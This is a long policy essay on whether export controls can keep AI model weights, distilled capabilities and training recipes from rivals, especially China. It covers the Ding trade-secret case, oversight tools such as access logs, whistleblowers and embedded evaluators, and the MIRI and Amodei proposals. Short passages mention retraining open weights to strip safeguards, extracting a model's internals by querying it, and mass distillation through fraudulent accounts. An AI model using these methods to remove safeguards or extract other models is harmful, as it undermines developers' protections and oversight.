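Many developers also give their weights away, because free models attract users and outside engineers who improve them. American developers can do this without an export licence.

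Developers can't take back model weights once they have published them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. A user who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable.

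The best open models are Chinese, so an American licence requirement for open release would have little effect on them, even if it survived a free-speech challenge. In December 2026 the top open model on one independent index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public since 4 November.

The effect of controlling closed American weights depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap was still a matter of months. If an open model will match a closed one in six months, even perfect security for the closed model delays foreign access to its general abilities by only six months. The delay may be longer for particular skills that open models lack or that their developers deliberately remove.

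A delay of months can still be useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, companies could use the time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally strong model. But that delay is much shorter than the years bomb designers needed even when they had the plans.

Open models' lag behind closed ones depends partly on how many chips open developers can use and partly on how much they can learn from the closed models.

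### Learning from the answers

A developer can transfer much of one model's capability to another without copying the weights, through a process called distillation. The developer sends the first model a large number of questions and trains the second to produce similar answers. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, and a rival can distill a laboratory's model by signing up as a customer.

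In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. If each answer ran to a thousand words, the answers would total about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the trillion-weight file. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was distilling American models.

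Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and outsiders have not been able to examine most of the evidence. Distillation probably shortened the accused developers' work, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A laboratory still needs chips, engineers and a good model of its own to use the distilled answers, and the accused developers have published research showing that they have all three.

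The US government took the complaints seriously. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the government would share information with the companies affected. By November The Business Times was reporting that a "distillation crackdown" and the limits on chips together threatened Chinese developers.

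Export law covers distillation poorly. Entry 4E091 would not have stopped it, because the weights never leave the server and the AI Diffusion Rule imposed no new restrictions on API access. Under BIS's older opinions, a foreign company that only sends questions to a model on an American server receives no export. It may be breaking its contract with the developer, whose terms of service usually forbid using the answers to train a competing model. The reasoning in the June letter would let BIS require a licence for such access, but Commerce withdrew the letter less than three weeks later. The legal basis for requiring one therefore remains doubtful unless a court upholds it or Congress passes the bill on remote access.

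Even with clear authority, BIS would depend on developers to identify their customers. A licence requirement for a named Chinese laboratory does little if the laboratory uses thousands of accounts under other names. Developers can look for coordinated accounts that send similar questions, and some show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because the full version is valuable for training. They can't withhold the answers, since customers pay for those.

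## Can export controls keep training recipes from spreading?

No entry on the American or Wassenaar control lists appears to cover the methods used to train general AI models. An engineer at an American laboratory can therefore usually explain them to a foreign colleague without the government's permission. Her employer may well sue her, because trade secrets are legally protected whether or not they are on a control list.

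Training recipes would be harder to add to a control list than model weights were, because a recipe has many parts, and some are much easier to pass on than others.

### What is in a recipe

A model's architecture is its plan, including how many layers of calculation it has and how they connect. It takes a page or two to describe. A developer that releases a model's weights has to release the architecture too, because nobody could run the weights without it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had an architecture close to that of DeepSeek's V3, which came out about half a year earlier, with some of the quantities changed.

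Outsiders can learn part of a closed model's architecture by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues worked out the internal width of two older OpenAI models with queries that cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

The data mixture is the choice of training text and the share of each type. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and raising the share of mathematics and programming, but it did not disclose the proportions or the sources. Outsiders can recover only rough hints. Hayase and colleagues showed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, reveals what text the developer built it from. They estimated that about 39 per cent of the text behind the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o was not in English. But a developer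 can train the model on a different mixture from the one used to build the tokenizer.

The optimiser adjusts the weights during training, and its settings take up very little space. DeepSeek published the main one, the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. For V3, the rate rose to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until the model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, and then fell to a tenth of that rate over the next 4.3 trillion. A rival could hardly work out this schedule from the finished weights, but anyone who has seen it can memorise it. These settings suit a model of V3's size and design, so a rival building something different would still have to run trials.

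Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a modified version of Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others had published online in 2024. At large scale, some of the model's internal scores grew out of control. Moonshot fixed this by shrinking the weights responsible whenever a score passed 100, and it reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in error. The fix can be described in one sentence, but Moonshot needed large training runs to learn that it was necessary.

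Reinforcement-learning environments are practice tasks that a computer can mark, such as a broken program with tests that show whether the model has fixed it. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek described how it generated more than 1,800 environments with 85,000 prompts, and included an example. A reader can learn the method from the report but still has to build the environments, which is a large software project. Examining the finished model reveals little about which tasks it was trained on.

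Engineering practice is the hardest part to write down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers who have been through such a run recognise faults that a newcomer would spend days tracing. Some of this practice can still be written as code. In February 2025, for example, DeepSeek published several of the programs it uses to move data between chips and speed up calculations.

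| Part of the recipe | Can someone write it down briefly? | Does it need practice? | Can rivals infer it from released weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Data mixture | The proportions, yes; the filtering, less so | Some | Only roughly |
| Optimiser settings | Yes | Some, to adapt them | Mostly no |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | The idea, yes; the tasks, no | A good deal | Hardly at all |
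| Engineering practice | Partly, as code | Yes | No |

A training recipe also includes knowledge of what failed. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, but this left out the earlier research and trials. In its January 2025 report on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, DeepSeek briefly described two well-known methods that had not worked. Most laboratories publish less about their failures, so a rival may have to learn about them by hiring someone who was there.

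### Defining a recipe in law

The Commerce Department has considered controlling AI methods before. In November 2018 it asked for public comment on a long list of emerging technologies that included neural networks and reinforcement learning. In January 2020 it followed with a temporary and very narrow control on software for training neural networks to find objects in images of the earth's surface. The control applied only if the software had a graphical interface and performed several specified functions, so an official could check a product against it in an afternoon.

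Later controls did not cover training methods either. Entry 4E091 covered a model's weights but not the methods that produced them. The entries on chips and computers cover the technology for making the hardware, not how to train a model on it. The rules on dangerous recipients and uses still apply to recipes, as they do to weights.

A general entry would have to name a performance level and then control the information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching it. This works fairly well for carbon fibre, where a particular heating schedule gives a particular stiffness, but much the same learning-rate schedule can train a model for a student project or a frontier model. Officials would control very little of a recipe if they read "peculiarly responsible" strictly, and much of what universities teach about machine learning if they read it loosely.

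Recipes can also change faster than officials can license them. Moonshot published its k1.5 model in January 2025 and followed it in July with Kimi K2, which used a different optimiser and a new way of generating practice tasks. American export licence applications took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, so a laboratory that applied to share its data mixture with a foreign engineer might change the mixture before it got an answer. A broad licence for the whole project would avoid the delay, but officials would be approving methods that did not yet exist.

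Publication also limits what such a control can protect. If an American laboratory had discovered Moonshot's remedy first and officials had controlled its export, the control would have protected very little after July 2025, when Moonshot published the same method in its report.

### The chip exclusion of 2022

The United States has already had to decide whether to apply the deemed-export rule to an industry much like AI. In October 2022 it restricted advanced chips, the machines that make them and the related technology. Companies needed a licence to send this technology to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse. But BIS excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports from this requirement, so a firm in California could still teach the technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office.

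A year later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that the exclusion could let China obtain technology useful to its armed forces. BIS had told the inspector general's staff that it relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking what foreign employees could see, but it did not check whether those systems worked. Without applications, BIS also lost the information it would have used to judge whether a particular person should have access.

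BIS had made the choice deliberately, after discussing it with the National Security Council and getting clearance from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The agencies had concluded that licensing could harm American companies' innovation and technological leadership. BIS's governing law requires it to weigh that harm, because the law treats such leadership as part of national security.

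BIS then asked the public about the exclusion. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), most comments supported it. Supporters predicted that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force out experienced employees and disrupt planning. BIS kept the exclusion, and officials said that the security benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would send technology home illegally.

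They also argued that a Chinese engineer who learns controlled technology in California still needs a licence to send it to China, and that a deemed-export licence would not physically stop her from sending it. They added that the State Department has usually vetted her for a visa as well. The argument fairly describes what a licence can do, though Commerce can attach conditions and refuse the riskiest applicants.

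The inspector general accepted the exclusion but wanted BIS to reduce the risk it created. He noted that the public had commented on whether to keep the exclusion, but BIS had never asked about safeguards. His inspectors had checked a random sample of 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved for China over five years, and found none approved against the rules. This kind of check isn't possible under the exclusion, because companies don't have to apply. In August 2024 BIS agreed to his recommendation and planned more outreach to the affected companies, but it still had no programme for testing their controls.

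No later rule appears to have ended the exclusion. In September 2024 BIS took a middle approach for quantum computing. It let employers share newly controlled technology with staff from countries such as China under a general licence, but required annual reports on those staff, so officials would at least know which companies were sharing it.

A strict rule on recipes would affect a similar workforce. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied the backgrounds of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those with Chinese degrees have since become permanent residents or citizens, so the deemed-export rule would not apply to them. The others would have to stop work on the recipe or wait for a licence. Commerce restricted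 Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 and exempted the company's foreign staff two weeks later.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft of AI know-how involved an employee who had permission to see most of what he took. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to write software that helps chips train large models efficiently. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to his personal account. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he pasted the contents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade Google's monitoring.

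Ding took more than 2,000 pages in all. They described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. This material belonged mostly to the engineering side of a training recipe and included no model weights or lists of training data. Ding evidently thought it was worth having in writing. A document he sent to members of his Chinese start-up's chat group claimed that they only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

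Google missed the uploads for about a year and a half, although it logged file transfers and used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022, and at one point a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make him appear to be at work. Ding did not tell Google that one Chinese company had offered him a job as chief technology officer, or that he later founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan.

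On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, according to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing. They learned that he had pitched to investors there as Zhisuan's chief executive, then checked his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

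Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, and later with economic espionage, but not with breaking export controls. As in the TSMC case, they did not have to prove that the files had crossed a border or match each one to a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security still included his arrest among its 2024 results in *Export Enforcement*, so its totals can include cases in which prosecutors did not use export law.

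In January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to the judge, the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

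On 1 September the former Google engineer received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay Google nearly $190,000, plus a fine that Miller puts at $2,500 and Business Today puts at $25,000 (*Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years. Roth received four years and Sun received 38 months for breaking the arms export rules.

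The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a start-up programme), and three related entities. It used a law on the theft of American trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

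### Engineers who change employers

There would probably have been no case against Ding if he had not copied files. An engineer who takes only what she remembers faces much less legal risk, especially in California, where many of the leading laboratories are. The state refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Its courts have also rejected the argument that a former employee should be barred from a new job because she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there.

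Recent lawsuits between AI companies therefore tend to focus on files. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring several xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. In her view, xAI had described what its former employees did but had not plausibly alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI.

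In a similar dispute, Scale AI, which prepares training data, sued its competitor Mercor in September 2025 over more than 100 documents that a former Scale employee had allegedly kept. Mercor replied that the employee had old files in a personal account but that the company had never opened them.

These companies are all American, so their disputes provide little direct evidence about export controls. But they show how much a well-funded owner with full access to its own logs must prove before a court will act. A government trying to prosecute someone for explaining a recipe abroad would usually have less evidence.

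Researchers also move to China openly. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, in early 2025, and later that year Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Nobody has accused either of taking anything. They presumably brought years of experience training large models, and general skill of this kind belongs to the researcher.

### China's controls

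China has been more willing than the United States to put AI methods on an export list. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports. One entry covered technology for recommending content to individuals based on their data, so ByteDance then needed Chinese approval to hand over the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos.

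The wording is broad enough to describe many phone apps. Chinese officials can decide case by case what it covers, so they don't have to write a threshold, but companies can't be sure which products are covered. The control visibly affected the takeover of TikTok's American business. When a group of mostly non-Chinese investors took over the business in January 2026, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the new company.

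China has reportedly restricted people's travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to give up their passports. China does not appear to have published any such rule. A travel ban covers know-how that no control list can describe, because it keeps the people who have that know-how in the country. But researchers lose the chance to learn from foreign colleagues, and those with the best offers have a reason to leave before a ban applies to them.

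The start-up Manus had tried leaving China early. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research for users, and built it largely on other companies' models. Manus launched the agent from China in March 2025, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Meta bought the company in December for more than $2 billion.

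The Chinese authorities reviewed the sale anyway. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. China blocked the deal on national security grounds that spring, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the order came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency.

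*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from the period since the sale. Even the state-run China Daily called such a reversal rare (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

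China was able to undo Meta's purchase of a company that no longer had offices there, probably because the founders and Meta both had reasons not to defy the Chinese government. But the two companies had already worked together for up to five months, and China can't make Meta's engineers forget whatever they learned about building agents.

### How long does a secret last?

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is the best example of rivals finding a method quickly. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning but kept the details secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a report on a comparable model. Both companies had mainly rewarded their models for correct answers and had not used some of the more complicated techniques that outsiders expected. Mark Chen,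 OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

The rediscovery may have been less independent than it sounds, since OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The release of o1 also revealed that this line of research worked, which is valuable to know and which a company can't keep secret while selling the product.

Within days of DeepSeek publishing its method, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle with about $30 of computing. Copying the full result was harder because DeepSeek had not released its training data or code. The company Hugging Face started a public project to recreate them, and by May 2025 it had matched one of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using a new collection of 350,000 worked solutions. Without the original data, a capable team needed about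 four months to do this, even though it had the weights and the report.

Secrecy seems to have lasted longer for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 without disclosing its size, data or training method, partly for competitive reasons. The first open model to match it broadly was arguably Meta's largest Llama 3.1, which came out 16 months later. Secrecy explains only part of that delay, because Meta also needed thousands of chips and a lot of money.

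Companies behave as if a few months matter. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had agreements barring some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while it kept paying them. The company probably believes that what these researchers know would help a rival, and that it would help less after a year.

The value of a delay can be estimated from the rate at which training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival whose methods are *m* months behind needs about this much more computing for the same result:

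extra computing = 6^(*m*/12)

| Months behind | Computing needed, compared with the leader |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 2.4 times |
| 12 | 6 times |

These are upper estimates of what secrecy achieves, because they assume that the whole improvement comes from methods the rival lacks. Many improvements are public. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. A rival with plenty of chips can also make up for a six-month delay by using more of them, so secrecy about recipes is worth more when export controls keep the rival short of chips.

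The known cases of rediscovery are also a biased sample, because outsiders learn that a laboratory had a secret when somebody else finds it or an insider talks. Secrets that have lasted are missing from the examples, and some laboratories may have methods that their rivals have failed to find for years. Methods that leave little trace in a model's answers, such as how to filter the data or keep a huge training run from failing, are the most likely to stay secret, but they are also the easiest for a competitor to acquire by hiring the right person.

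## Which controls on AI know-how does the record favour?

A government may want to keep AI know-how from a rival, or it may want to agree with that rival that neither will do or share certain research. These aims need different controls, because in an agreement the other government is a partner that might also break the terms.

Export law relies heavily on exporters who want to comply. Boeing and RTX, for example, reported their own violations. A research agreement can't rely on such cooperation, because a government that is secretly breaking it will not report itself and may order its laboratories to keep quiet. Export law also grew out of efforts to keep technology from rivals, and it regulates little of what citizens do at home. Two American researchers can discuss a controlled method in California without a licence, but an agreement might have to stop them from developing it at all.

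The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a government can hide such work. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspectors, and went on to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret programme. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

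Governments could use five main instruments to control AI know-how:

| Instrument | What it can observe | Who would report a breach | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and vetting by nationality | Who applies to learn something | The employer or university | Delays and lost recruits | Citizens need no licence, and nobody hears later conversations |
| Security duties and access logs | Who opened or copied a file | The laboratory | Slower research, less privacy | Remembered knowledge leaves no log entry |
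| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Whatever insiders know | A colleague | Awards, some false reports | No insider objects, or none dares to speak |
| Review before publication | Papers that authors submit | The author or a reader | Slower science, free-speech disputes | Secret work never reaches the reviewer |
| Inspectors and interviews | Work at sites they can enter | The inspector | Intrusion, risk of leaks | The work moves to a hidden site |

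The record favours security duties and access logs for keeping know-how from a rival and, less strongly, whistleblowers and inspectors for a research agreement.

### Vetting foreign researchers

Many foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate from Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before they start work in certain sensitive subjects. Applicants list their studies, jobs, publications, referees and funding, and officials check these against academic and official records. The Foreign Office can therefore consider the particular person and project before any know-how is passed on, when a refusal can still prevent it.

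The official guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, exempts citizens of 38 countries, including dual nationals who use a passport from one of them. It also exempts foreigners settled permanently in Britain. The scheme covers only employers licensed to sponsor foreign students, so a commercial AI laboratory would normally fall outside it.

Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022, about 2 per cent of that year's 50,000 applicants, according to Technology Times (2023). Nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done, so these figures don't measure how many harmful transfers the scheme prevented. Outsiders also can't easily check the decisions. The Foreign Office cited national security when it declined to publish a breakdown of earlier refusals, and the Information Rights Tribunal dismissed an appeal to release it.

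The drawbacks are easier to see. In a parliamentary debate in January 2026, published by Westminster Brief, a minister said that officials processed about 98 per cent of some 35,000 ATAS applications a year within 30 working days, which leaves about 700 that took longer. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, said that some applicants had waited up to six months. She added that ATAS had affected the start dates of a tenth of the university's students who needed it, and that delays had led companies to withdraw from research projects elsewhere.

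Vetting by nationality can stop some people from learning a method, but it doesn't stop a citizen from later taking it abroad. It would help even less in enforcing an agreement to restrict research, because a government that wanted to break it could staff a secret laboratory with its own citizens.

### Making laboratories guard their methods

A security duty applies to everyone in a laboratory, whatever their nationality. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that leading developers be required to secure their whole development environment against threats from outside and inside the company. For training recipes, this could mean limiting who may read the full data mixture, recording each time someone opens it, and checking for unusual copying.

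The law would have to require laboratories to review their access logs as well as keep them, since Google had logged Ding's uploads long before it noticed them. For know-how, the more important use of these logs is to identify who has learned a method, so that the laboratory can pay particular attention when one of those people resigns.

Restricting access also hinders the organisation that does it, as it did in the covert weapons programmes that Ouagrham-Gormley studied. If an AI laboratory splits a recipe among many teams, engineers may repeat failed experiments because they can't read about each other's work. It makes sense to restrict the few documents that would save a rival the most time and leave ordinary discussion unrestricted.

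A government running a secret project could delete or falsify its laboratory's logs, so outsiders checking an agreement to restrict research would need to know that the records were complete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests monitoring software overseen by international inspectors, or a cryptographically signed record of a laboratory's code. Both would cover only laboratories that inspectors knew about.

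### Rewarding people who speak up

A whistleblower can report things that are never logged, such as a manager's instruction to hide a customer's name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects thanks to their information. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed similar awards for people who report export control violations.

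Such awards would work much better for violations that bring large penalties. At the commission's rates, an informant could have received between $9.5 million and $28.5 million of the $95 million that Cadence paid the Commerce Department. But the commission makes awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, and the average deemed-export fine in GAO's figures was far smaller. A scheme to uncover know-how transfers would need a fixed minimum reward, or nobody would have a financial reason to report the typical case.

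Pasechnik's defection is evidence both for and against relying on whistleblowers. He was a senior insider and gave Western governments information that years of intelligence work had not, but tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme and very few had spoken to foreigners about it. Soviet citizens who did so risked their lives. A scheme to protect whistleblowers under a research agreement would therefore have to offer more than job security, and some proposals include asylum for the informant's family. Informants would also have to know about the scheme, trust it and be able to get their information out.

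### Reviewing papers before publication

Officials who review a paper before publication can stop a secret from becoming public, but only if the author submits the paper. The United States has reviewed some inventions this way since 1951, when a law let the government order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. The bird flu dispute shows how hard it is to decide which research needs permission. In AI, officials would have many more papers to review, and a long delay could make a paper out of date.

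Reviewers are also much less useful if people learn from the absence of the withheld papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Controls on know-how can also prevent outsiders from checking research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated purpose was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions may well have protected some of Anthropic's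 know-how, but they also prevented readers from checking METR's conclusions. METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on it.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors live nearby, walk round the plant and talk to its staff. They work for a regulator that can shut the plant down. They also have physical things to check, while an inspector of AI know-how would have few.

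The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but no one can know how well an inspection would work against a government determined to hide something.

Anthropic began a voluntary version of resident inspection in October 2026, giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outsiders to see evidence it can't publish, such as information about training. The evaluators can compare what managers say with what engineers do. But each evaluator is another person who may learn valuable methods, so a laboratory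 that embeds outsiders needs the same access limits and leaving procedures for them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. METR's main recourse would be to publish a critical report. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. A law could fix that by guaranteeing access and letting a regulator choose the evaluators, although the regulator would still have to find experts without close ties to such a small industry.

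### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States, the EU, Japan and Russia tried a different way to stop weapons know-how from spreading. They set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre opened in Kyiv. The centres gave scientists a reason to stay in their own countries and kept them in touch with foreign colleagues, so the sponsors had some idea of where the scientists were.

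Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it. This is some of the best evidence that any control on know-how changes what people intend to do, though it relies on what the scientists told an interviewer.

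Such programmes can pay the wrong people. In 2007, GAO examined projects under a similar Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the scientists in them had not claimed any weapons experience. Such programmes also depend on the host government. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan. For AI, the grants would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in any industry, but they would need to cover far fewer people.

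### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²² and prohibit research into substantially better training methods. States could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist the prohibited research, so a conversation between two citizens in their own office could break the rules.

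The research ban is meant to stop better training methods from eroding the limits on computing. Training becomes illegal at a hundred times the amount of computing at which monitoring begins. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in just over four years a developer could match the capability of a banned model with a training run too small to be monitored. At the sixfold rate in more recent research, it would take about two and a half years.

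The treaty assumes that the people who could break the research ban are few enough to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Each country would keep in touch with researchers in related fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview them and track where they worked. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent them from reporting a violation.

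There are good reasons to doubt that this would catch a secret project. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. But Scher argues that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster, where inspectors could look for undeclared training methods.

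Scher also estimates that a criminal ban would cut research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Ten per cent of 5,000 researchers would be 500 people, more than twice the 199 authors listed in DeepSeek's V3 report. Scattered researchers working illegally would struggle to collaborate as DeepSeek's team did, but a government could bring them together in one place.

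The treaty's inspection rules are weakest when the suspect is a great power. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council agreed by consensus. China and the United States would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of itself. Their intelligence services would still watch each other, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but these are much weaker checks than the Chemical Weapons Convention provides on paper.

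Critics may also fear that governments would use the monitoring of researchers for political repression. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to build superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the winner's hands. This reply will persuade only readers who share their forecast, and it doesn't explain how a researcher in an authoritarian state could challenge an unjust accusation. Safeguards such as narrow limits on what officials may ask would help where courts are independent.

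AI itself may undermine the treaty's approach of keeping track of experts through interviews. If AI systems do most of the research, a government needs few human experts and can copy the systems on to hidden chips, where interviewers can't keep track of them.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

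In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a controlled pace at the frontier. According to a summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

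This plan depends much less on being able to track know-how than MIRI's treaty does. Evaluators would check what a known company does with its own models, and would not need to find out what a former employee says in another country. Amodei would rely on export controls to maintain the lead over China. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not cover someone who took a recipe to a small start-up until the start-up neared the frontier.

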